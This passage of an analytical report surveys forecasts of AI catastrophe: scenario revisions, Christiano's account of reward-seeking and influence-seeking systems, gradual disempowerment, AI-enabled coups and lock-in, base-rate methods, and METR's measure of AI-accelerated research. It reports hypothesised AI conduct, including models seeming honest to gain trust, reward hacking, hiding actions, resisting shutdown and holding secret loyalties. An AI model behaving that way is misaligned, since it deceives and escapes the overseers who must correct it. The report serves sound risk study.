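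The largest revision came in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. A speed-up that large by November had a probability below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Mowshowitz puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat below one half.

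All these revisions concern capability and provide no evidence about whether Agent-4 would turn out misaligned or could deceive everyone who mattered for three years. A scenario in which everything went well could include all the same events up to the summer of 2027.

### Systems learn to score well

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the sudden AI takeover a stereotype and described a slower loss of control. He argued that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test a thousand ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the best, but it has no similar test for whether it has helped Bob work out if Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning therefore improves people's ability to persuade Bob much more than their ability to advise him.

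In one scenario, AI systems across a whole economy learn to improve the measures they are given in harmful ways. Companies set their systems to raise profits, and the systems eventually find that manipulating customers and capturing regulators works best. Police forces use AI to reduce complaints, and the AI increasingly does this by hiding failures and suppressing the complaints. For a while, people notice such problems and improve their measures. As the world becomes harder to understand, they need AI systems for that job too, and those systems also learn from measures. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really are getting richer and what the systems do looks a lot like corporate lobbying. A state that slows its use of AI falls behind its rivals.

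Christiano adds a second danger, which can develop within the first. Training keeps whatever strategies score well, and a system that wanted influence would score well because people use systems that perform well. He does not know how often training would produce such systems. Instrumental convergence gives reason to fear they would be common. However, training makes small changes to strategies that already succeed, so a system might acquire roughly the right aims before it was capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. Thorstad's point that developers do not pick aims at random weakens the argument from instrumental convergence, but it gives less reason to think developers could detect an influence-seeking system once they had one. If they give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, such a system would gain the most influence by seeming honest.

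Society could reach a point where it cannot recover from many automated systems failing at once. Before then, an influence-seeking system does best by being useful. Afterwards, it may have more to gain from the disorder. A war or cyberattack could put some systems in conditions they were not trained for. Their failures would create unfamiliar conditions for other systems, and the people trying to restore order would depend on machines that were failing too. This would differ from an ordinary disaster because powerful systems seeking influence would remain afterwards. Christiano also describes a quiet version in which a military leader gives an order and nothing happens. Managing small failures well might even make things worse, because people would not have a medium-sized failure to alarm them.

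The slow part of the scenario ends in a flawed realisation, in which civilisation spreads through the stars but human values have little influence over it. The crash could leave humans disempowered or kill everyone.

In Christiano's recent account, these events happen inside AI companies and take only months. He had allowed for this in the earlier essay, where he wrote that with fast enough progress the same problems would occur within a laboratory instead of across the world. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Patel, he says that companies are automating AI development itself and that, if this leads quickly to superintelligence, people will quite likely lose control at some point. He puts the risk of a takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%. By a takeover he means that AI systems are in charge and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen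 trying to stop the US military. In a lecture that Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*, he said that many people might well die and that, even if they did not, human self-determination would end.

Christiano helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton now regard it as a temporary fix because it rewards high scores rather than real help. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls the pursuit of high scores by unintended means "reward hacking" and finds that more capable models do it in more sophisticated ways. Cheating on a task is not the same as seeking power, but Christiano connected the two in a September 2026 statement, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026). He said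 that a system trained to get as much reward as possible may undermine human control, gather resources and hide what it has done to get more reward.

He gives several reasons why people might fail to regain control. In an AXRP podcast interview (2021), he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI system that did not want the arrangement reversed. A system resisting a shutdown could also recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his remark that a person in the street would not know whether the trouble came from AI, a government abusing it or technology companies.

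Slowing down may not work either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, according to Christiano, an adversary could steal a model or the method for building it, and carry on after its developers had stopped for safety. Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which might take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share this view.

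Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have told much the same story in 2016, apart from the timing. A story can last ten years because it is right or because few observations would count against it.

### Institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system seeking power. The process starts with ordinary competition. As machines become cheaper and better than people at one job after another, including management, art and companionship, employers who keep people on fall behind those who replace them.

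Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not work without human participation. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it were funded by taxes on a few AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to do so, and a general strike would do it little harm. Voting and consumer choice might continue, but they would have less influence.

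Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might not stop this loss of control in time because the pressures behind it reinforce one another. Citizens might use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing policy and public opinion. The new policies let them replace more people, which brings in more profit. States also compete, so a country that protected human work might become poorer and weaker than its neighbours.

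The argument shows more convincingly that institutions would have less reason to serve people than that they would stop doing so. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies are afraid to anger them. But those governments rely on human soldiers, police and civil servants, most of whom expect to draw a pension one day. Nobody has seen what happens to the rights of a whole population when neither the economy nor the army needs it. People who owned the machines or had trustworthy AI advisers might keep their influence much longer than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

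People cannot regain control once nobody relies on them to work, pay taxes or fight, because refusing to do these things no longer gives them leverage. No particular day marks this point. People then remain permanently disempowered, though quite possibly comfortable, while technology keeps advancing. Whether most of the value is lost depends on what the new economy produces and for whom. Alignment research does not obviously help, because a company could replace its staff with AI systems that did exactly what it asked, and reliable systems would make the replacement more attractive.

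### A few people take power and keep it

A coup needs soldiers to turn up and officials to pass on orders, and it collapses if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could do this work instead. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems that obeyed nobody else. An executive at an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty to that executive, which they would hide from other users and build into the successors they helped to design. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for hacking, strategy and weapons research.

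Such a coup requires AI systems that obey the plotters, so alignment has to succeed at least to that extent. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the disaster happens because alignment fails. Better alignment methods would make Agent-4 less dangerous, but they would also make a would-be dictator's systems more reliable, unless developers also trained those systems to refuse to help with a coup. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* closely resembles the coup scenario because it leaves a small committee in control of superintelligence.

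A regime can lose power when its leader dies, the heirs want something else, its guards change sides or a foreign army invades. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) examine which of these threats would remain for a regime run by AI systems. They conclude that such a regime could pursue nearly any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if the world's main powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

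The first part of their case is about storing information. Suppose that a regime keeps its constitution in three places, and that any one copy of a given binary digit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong by the end of a year, independently of the other copies. Every year a machine compares the three and corrects the odd one out. The digit is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same year:

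3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the chance of that drops to about one in a hundred million. Adding more copies lowers it further. Extra copies don't protect against a fault they all share, or against an intruder who can reach all of them.

A perfectly preserved text still needs someone to interpret and enforce it. Human judges drift from the intentions of a constitution's founders, partly because new judges grow up in a different world. An AI regime could store a system that understood what the founders meant, start a fresh copy for each hard case and reset it afterwards. It could use the same method for its police. The scattered copies in MacAskill's example could also watch one another for drift, and if their designers had succeeded, the copies would not want to change sides.

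The regime would still face outside rivals, natural disasters too large for its defences and mistakes in its own design. It would have to remove the rivals early, so the point of no return probably comes when no independent power could overthrow it and its enforcers no longer need human consent. Until then, it is an ordinary dictatorship. A constitution that forbids new technology leads to permanent stagnation. One that allows technology but directs it to the founders' purposes may lead to a flawed realisation, although people could in principle lock in something good, such as a ban on slavery. Because people rule at first, this is not strictly AI dominance, but it becomes hard to distinguish from it once the founders are dead and only the machines can interpret the constitution.

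### A disaster without recovery

The simplest case is Nielsen's "recipe for ruin". For example, someone could use AI to design a pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. An accident could do comparable damage. Even without influence-seeking systems, Christiano's crash would involve a chain of breakdowns in power, transport and food supply, in a society that has forgotten how to run them by hand.

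The damage is permanent only if civilisation collapses and the survivors never rebuild it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thinks that people would probably recover even from the loss of most of the population, though he worries that much of the easily reached coal would already be burnt. Recovery fails if the survivors are too few or too scattered to keep a population going, or if they lack a resource or knowledge that industry needs. It could also fail if the recipe for ruin is easy to rediscover, because each new civilisation might find it and collapse again.

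This scenario requires neither superintelligence nor a hostile machine, and someone could trigger it with systems not much better than today's. The damage is less certain to be permanent, because most disasters people can imagine would leave enough survivors, books and tools to rebuild. If recovery did fail, humanity would go extinct or stagnate permanently, and technological progress would stop for machines as well as people. This scenario therefore comes closest to the ordinary meaning of blocked progress, although it involves no AI takeover.

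### AI as a normal technology

By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world only as fast as people and organisations can change, and that people will stay in charge while it does. "Normal" here does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

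Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them, and they argue that each stage has its own delays. Before a hospital can rely on a diagnostic model, someone has to test it on the hospital's own patients, decide who is liable for mistakes and change how the doctors work. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades too, however quickly the models improve.

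Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that capability automatically gives a system power. People decide which systems may move money, run machinery or change their own code, and they can audit those systems, restrict their permissions and switch them off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work. They think that a system which followed instructions in absurd and harmful ways would fail at small jobs and never be given an important one. Christiano's story challenges this point, since an influence-seeking system would do the small jobs very well and people would give it important ones because of that record.

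The two camps agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. In a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and others agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a system that can do nearly everything people can do. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about when it will arrive and how much time the world will have to adapt before then.

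Some observations would help decide between these scenarios, but fewer than one might hope. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow adoption, and Patel raised similar evidence with Christiano when he asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. But the decisive events of *AI 2027* happen inside one company, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, is not evidence against it. AI research itself would provide better evidence. A sudden takeover would become more plausible if AI systems did more and more of the research and progress kept speeding up, and less plausible if they did nearly all of it but progress stalled for lack of chips or experiments.

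For systems trained to score well, the important evidence is whether corrections last. The normal view predicts that when developers find a form of cheating and train it away, it will become less common even where nobody is checking. Christiano's view predicts that it will decline only where developers can detect it. But he also expects systems to recognise tests and adjust to them, so a test that finds no cheating would be consistent with either view.

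Gradual disempowerment is harder still to separate from normal technology, because both begin with decades of adoption through ordinary markets and laws. They differ in whether people can go back. If a ministry dropped an AI system, returned the work to its staff and suffered no great loss, that would be evidence that people were still in charge. If no organisation could do this without great loss, and changes of government no longer changed how the AI systems behaved, that would be evidence that people had lost control. For a coup, the relevant facts are who can command the most capable systems and whether anyone outside that group can inspect them. For a disaster, the relevant fact is whether vaccines and software repairs arrive faster than the attacks.

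| Scenario | Trigger | Mechanism | When recovery fails | Form of blocked progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | AI automates AI research | A misaligned system designs its successors and wins people's trust | People can check AI only with AI that shares its aims | Extinction in the biological sense, or flawed realisation |
| Systems trained to score well | Companies and states hand decisions to AI trained on measurable goals | Measures come apart from real aims, and influence-seeking systems spread | Society can't cope with many automated systems failing together | Disempowerment and flawed realisation, possibly extinction |
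| Gradual disempowerment | Machines out-compete people at most work | Economy, state and culture lose their reasons to serve people | People have nothing left to withhold | Permanent disempowerment while technology advances |
| Human seizure of power | A small group controls the most capable systems | AI replaces the people who could have refused to help | No rival power remains and AI enforces the rules | Permanent stagnation or flawed realisation |
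| Disaster without recovery | Misuse of AI, or an accident | Damage spreads faster than the response, and civilisation collapses | Survivors can't rebuild, or keep collapsing again | Extinction or permanent stagnation |
| Normal technology | AI improves and organisations adopt it slowly | Tests, laws and supervision keep pace | It does not fail | None |

### What scenarios are good for, and how they mislead

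Anyone writing a scenario has to say what happens at each step, which lets readers object to a particular one. It is easy to assert that a superintelligence would outwit its developers, but much harder to say whom it would have to deceive in a given month and what those people would be looking at. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, was specific enough for MIRI to criticise it as implausible.

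A scenario with dates can also be used to measure how fast AI is progressing. Kokotajlo explains in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that he writes a detailed scenario, waits, checks whether the world is roughly following it, and then adjusts the scenario's speed. By August 2026, he and his colleagues judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The automation of coding had gone much as they wrote, but as far as they could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the scenario. Their least accurate prediction was of a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI.

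A scenario can also be useful for planning, even if its author doesn't think it likely. The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the United States and China could agree to a slowdown that each could verify, spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Kokotajlo calls it a proposal rather than a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

The detail that makes a scenario useful also makes it less likely to be true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026) that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but that it is worth working out specific hypotheses even when each is unlikely. Adding a step to a story can never make it more probable. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, a five-step story has a probability of about 33%, and a ten-step story has a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>,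 or about 11%.

Readers tend to find a scenario more believable when it has more detail, although added detail can't make it more probable. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked other forecasters for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension of relations. The forecasters gave the second event about three times the probability, although it can't happen unless the first one does. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and a story is easier to believe when it gives reasons for its events, as *AI 2027* does throughout.

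The danger can be substantial even if each story about it is improbable. Twenty mutually exclusive stories, each with a 1% chance, add up to a 20% chance that one of them happens. Many details in these stories are also unnecessary to the outcome. If the Chinese competitor in *AI 2027* were two years behind, the committee might still make the same decision for commercial reasons. Christiano says in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that he could cut almost any single claim from his account and still have some risk left. He had written in *What failure looks like* that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

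The probabilities of these scenarios can't simply be added together, because the scenarios overlap and nobody knows by how much. A coup could follow years of gradual disempowerment, and a stolen model could lead to a takeover or a pandemic. If one outcome has a 10% chance, another has an 8% chance, and there is a 5% chance that both happen, the chance of at least one is 13%, not 18%.

Anyone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe by adding up known scenarios may also give too little weight to those nobody has thought of. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, including a branch for "all other problems", and asked how likely each was. When the researchers left out several of the main causes, people should have moved the missing probability to that branch, but they moved far too little of it, and so did experienced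 mechanics. But people also fail to imagine ways things could turn out well, such as an unexpected technical solution or a scandal that stops a project in time, and writers have less reason to describe these because they make duller stories.

A scenario's accurate early predictions can also make its later ones seem better supported than they are. *AI 2027* was right about the automation of coding, which is good evidence that Kokotajlo and his co-authors understand how AI capabilities develop. It is weaker evidence for what Agent-4 does later, since many people who expect no takeover also expected AI to write most of the code. Kokotajlo's way of checking the scenario makes this problem a little worse. When events move slower or faster than the scenario, he adjusts its pace but keeps the plot. As long as events stay roughly on track, his check therefore provides very little evidence about the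 ending, though it is informative about the dates.

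## Historical comparisons and base rates

A forecaster can ask how often events comparable to an AI takeover have happened before, instead of imagining how a takeover might happen. Pandemics show how this normally works. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) counts three that killed more than 3% of the world's population, the earliest being the Antonine Plague, which began in about AD 165. Three in roughly 1,860 years is a rate of 0.16% a year, or about 1.6% a decade. The forecaster starts from that base rate and adjusts it for whatever makes the present different, perhaps raising it for air travel and lowering it for vaccines.

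A base-rate estimate depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. The choice hardly matters for car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suppose that different sets of accident records might give estimates 20% apart, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. No country had left the euro by 2015, so someone estimating the chance that Greece would leave could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who gave this example, thinks such comparisons are still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit did.

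Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, and not just the view that they are frequencies. A forecaster who states a degree of belief has still judged which past cases are relevant, but may not have said which ones.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, distinguishes reference classes, which need many closely similar cases, from analogies, which can rest on a few loosely similar ones. By that standard, most historical comparisons with AI are analogies.

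### Four kinds of precedent

*Homo sapiens* once shared the world with several other human species, all now extinct. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) says our own lineage probably drove some of them to extinction. If the reference class is human species that met *Homo sapiens*, the base rate of extinction is close to 100%. If it is all mammals that have lived alongside people, the rate is much lower, because most still exist. Neanderthals hunted the same animals on the same land as our ancestors, so which class fits AI better depends partly on how much machines would compete with people for the same resources. Machines need land, metals and a great deal of electricity, though not food.

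The surviving mammals are less reassuring if the question is about disempowerment, since many of them, like gorillas, now depend on what people decide. A more capable newcomer can create this dependence without any hostility, and to that extent the comparison with AI holds. It fails for the same reason as the gorilla comparison, which is that no displaced species designed or tested its successor, as people do with AI.

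Conquests are a closer match in one respect, since the losing side had governments, armies and some idea of what was happening. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than two hundred men, and Spain went on to rule an empire of millions. Disease and a civil war had already weakened the Incas. The British East India Company may be a better model for AI, because it came to trade. It gained the right to collect taxes, built an army and came to govern much of India, often with the help of local rulers who found it useful.

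These cases suggest that a small party with better technology and organisation can take over a much larger society, partly by using that society's own institutions. But the conquerors came from societies that could survive without the people they conquered, whereas AI systems still depend on human labour. The conquerors also wanted taxes, workers and converts, which gave them a reason to keep people alive. And the loss of control was often not permanent. India became independent in 1947, 190 years after the company's victory at Plassey.

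The famous conquests are also a biased sample. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, and Japan adopted foreign weapons and industry quickly enough to stay independent. To estimate how often the stronger side wins, a researcher would have to list the failures too and decide how large a technological advantage must be for a case to count.

Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, spread through most of the economy. They suggest a lower risk, because none of them has ever taken control from humanity. AI resembles them in that companies sell it, customers decide where to use it and governments can regulate it. But the main reason a steam engine never took control is that it couldn't, since it has no goals and cannot make plans. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that the industrial revolution, used as a reference class, provides no evidence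 about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

The industrial revolution also belongs among the conquests, because steamships and modern guns helped European states seize most of Africa in the late nineteenth century. Counting industrialisation as a harmless precedent means considering people in Britain, who kept control of their new machines, but not people in the Congo, who lost control of their country to foreigners with such machines.

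Past predictions of doom are a final comparison. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong, which is a reason to be wary of the next one. People who warn about AI have also had to move their dates, and *AI 2027* has revised its dates several times.

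William Miller based his failed prediction of the end of the world on the Bible, so his mistake is no evidence about machines. A long list of false alarms mostly shows how readily people raise them. Warnings about disasters that people could survive have a more mixed record. Epidemiologists were right to expect another pandemic before 2020, and warnings about the ozone layer led governments to act. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so a list of such predictions would contain only failures, however great the danger had been.

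### Laplace's rule and the starting date

A takeover by AI has never happened, so its observed frequency is zero. Few people would conclude that its probability is zero too. Forecasters often deal with this by using Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives the probability that it will happen in the next trial as

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, all values of that chance are equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

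Now take the probability of an AI takeover in the coming year, with each year as one trial and *s* = 0:

- Counting from about 1951, when programmers were writing the first game-playing programs, there have been 75 years without a takeover. The probability is 1/77, or 1.3%.
- Counting only the years in which capable AI agents have existed, there have been about three. The probability is 1/5, or 20%.
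- Counting only years in which superintelligence has existed, there have been none. The probability is 1/2, or 50%.

The highest answer is almost forty times the lowest, although all three use the same formula and nobody disputes the facts. The answers differ because they depend on which machines could have taken over if things had gone badly. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count when the event becomes much more likely, since a building cannot collapse before it is built. By that test, 1951 is a poor choice, because a program that played draughts could not have seized power and its failure to do so is not evidence of safety. The 50% figure is strictly the probability of a takeover in the first year of superintelligence, so it applies to the coming year only if superintelligence exists by then.

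The length of a trial is also arbitrary. After *n* trials without the event, Laplace's rule gives a probability of *t*/(*n* + *t* + 1) that it will happen at least once in the next *t* trials. Counting in months instead of years multiplies both *n* and *t* by twelve, which raises the probability. Sevilla and Erdil avoid this by treating time as continuous. If an event has not happened in *T* years, their formula gives a probability of *t*/(*T* + *t*) that it will happen in the next *t* years.

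| Years without a takeover | Laplace's rule, counting years | Laplace's rule, counting months | Sevilla and Erdil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 92% | No usable answer |

The methods give similar answers only when the record is long. Chile has had fourteen earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more since 1906, and Sevilla and Erdil calculated the chance of another before 2030 as 55.6% with their method and 60.5% with Laplace's rule. They warn that their method will perform badly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

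A trial can also be a technology instead of a period of time. Lists of general-purpose technologies include about two dozen. If none of 24 has taken over, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/26 chance, or about 4%, of doing so at some point in its history.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of something unprecedented because it always gives the first trial a probability of 50%. In 2003 the rule would have given the Gherkin, a newly built London skyscraper, an even chance of collapsing within a year. The paper proposes adding a number *M* to the denominator, so that the probability after *n* trials without the event is 1/(*n* + *M* + 2), and choosing *M* to make the first trial's probability reasonable. Someone who thinks a superintelligence has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over in its first year would set *M* at 98, and after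 three years without a takeover their estimate would still be about 1%. Someone who starts at 1 in 4 would set *M* at 2, and their estimate would fall to 14% after the same three years.

The remedy replaces a bad starting assumption with one the forecaster must supply. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applies this approach to the arrival of AGI. The forecaster chooses the probability for the first trial, the number of imaginary successes, the starting date and what counts as a trial. This makes the assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them. For an AI takeover, however, the first probability would have to come from intuition, theory or one of the disputed analogies.

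Whatever the value of *M*, the rule assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year, while AI systems are becoming more capable. If the danger grows with capability, an estimate based on past years will be too low. Better safeguards would have the opposite effect, and the rule cannot show which effect is stronger.

### The evidence from human survival

Humanity's own survival provides a much longer record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to estimate the greatest risk of extinction from natural causes, including causes nobody has identified. If the risk is constant at a rate μ per year, the probability of surviving for *t* years is

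P(survival) = e<sup>−μ*t*</sup>.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If they count the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. The fossil record fits these limits, since the typical human-like species seems to have lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years.

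The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Superintelligence would be new, so it has no track record (last row of the table). Nuclear weapons show how much a new technology can change the risk. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit.

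The limits also do not cover disempowerment, which a species can survive. They are useful mainly for comparison. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 is a little over 0.1% a century, so anyone who thinks AI has even a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century should consider it a greater danger than all natural causes combined.

### Catastrophes nobody could record

Even for natural disasters, some researchers think that our survival so far is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that observers always find that their own species has survived so far. Even if cosmic disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers who existed would be on a planet that had escaped by luck.

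*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) shows how looking only at survivors' histories might distort an estimate of risk. Suppose that, over a million years, a planet has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, and the inhabitants of another 50 survive one. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only one in eleven has an eruption in its past. Survivors who took that frequency as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If a disaster always kills everyone, no survivors will find one in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that such a record deserves no confidence as a guide to the risk.

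Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this effect undermined their limits. They assumed that a species takes time to become able to study its own past, and modelled that time in several ways. When the ability arose by chance at a constant rate, the limits changed by less than a factor of two. This is because if extinction were very likely each year, the few species that developed science before dying out would have done so early and would find that they had only a short history. The bias became severe only if developing science always took nearly the same very long time, which the researchers consider implausible.

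Thomas (2024) goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* and argues that no correction is needed. The volcano calculation leaves out the fact that survival is evidence about the risk. If eruptions were as common and deadly as in the example, the chance of surviving twenty periods would be 0.55<sup>20</sup>, or about six in a million. If the chance of an eruption were only one in eleven per period, the chance of surviving all twenty would be about 18%. People who have survived twenty periods therefore have strong evidence that eruptions are rare.

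The two effects cancel exactly. Let *p* be the chance of an eruption in each period and *q* the chance of surviving one. The probability of a record with *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all of them survived, is proportional to

*p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup> × *q*<sup>*k*</sup>.

The last factor does not contain *p*, so it doesn't affect which value of *p* fits the record best. That value is *k*/*n*, the observed frequency, as it would be for tosses of a biased coin.

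Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died. The Martian can clearly treat the long survival of humans as evidence that the risk is low. A human has the same evidence and also knows that they are the human, not the Martian, but Thomas sees no reason why this extra knowledge should change the estimate.

This seems right if the evidence is that life on this particular planet has survived. Someone who starts from the weaker fact that there are observers somewhere can still disagree, because a large enough universe, however dangerous, would contain a few planets where life survived by luck. Thomas accepts that philosophers disagree about how to reason from facts about who and where one is.

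Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem by using the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours, so the Earth's late formation suggests that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this reasoning is fundamentally mistaken and that the rate cannot be inferred from when the Earth formed. In any case, Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that only new technology makes possible.

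This dispute makes little difference for superintelligence, because survivors have no record of living with it to discount. Survivorship bias also matters less for outcomes that leave people alive, because disempowered people could still report that AI had taken over, if they recognised it. In the discussion of *We live in the luckiest timeline*, one reader similarly argued that the Cold War near misses at issue were no evidence of survivorship bias, because none of them would have ended humanity. Another replied that this holds only if the first reader is right about how bad they could have been. An AI system that tried to escape human control and failed would leave plenty of witnesses, so a count of such failures would be largely free of this bias.

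## Tests of AI systems and incidents in use

Developers and outside evaluators have started to give a model the same task many times and record how often it succeeds, cheats or does something it had no permission to do. This produces measured frequencies, which theory and scenarios cannot supply. But these tests have covered only small events, and nobody has yet observed an event large enough to block civilisation's progress.

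### How much AI speeds up AI research

The sudden-takeover scenarios begin with automated AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest assessment yet of how far that automation has gone. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team.

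Most of the evidence that METR could publish is a single score combining results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The real uncertainty is wider because, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the interval covers only errors in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

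The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that AI progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could have argued this, so outsiders might have missed the acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, much less confidently, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

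If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

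0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

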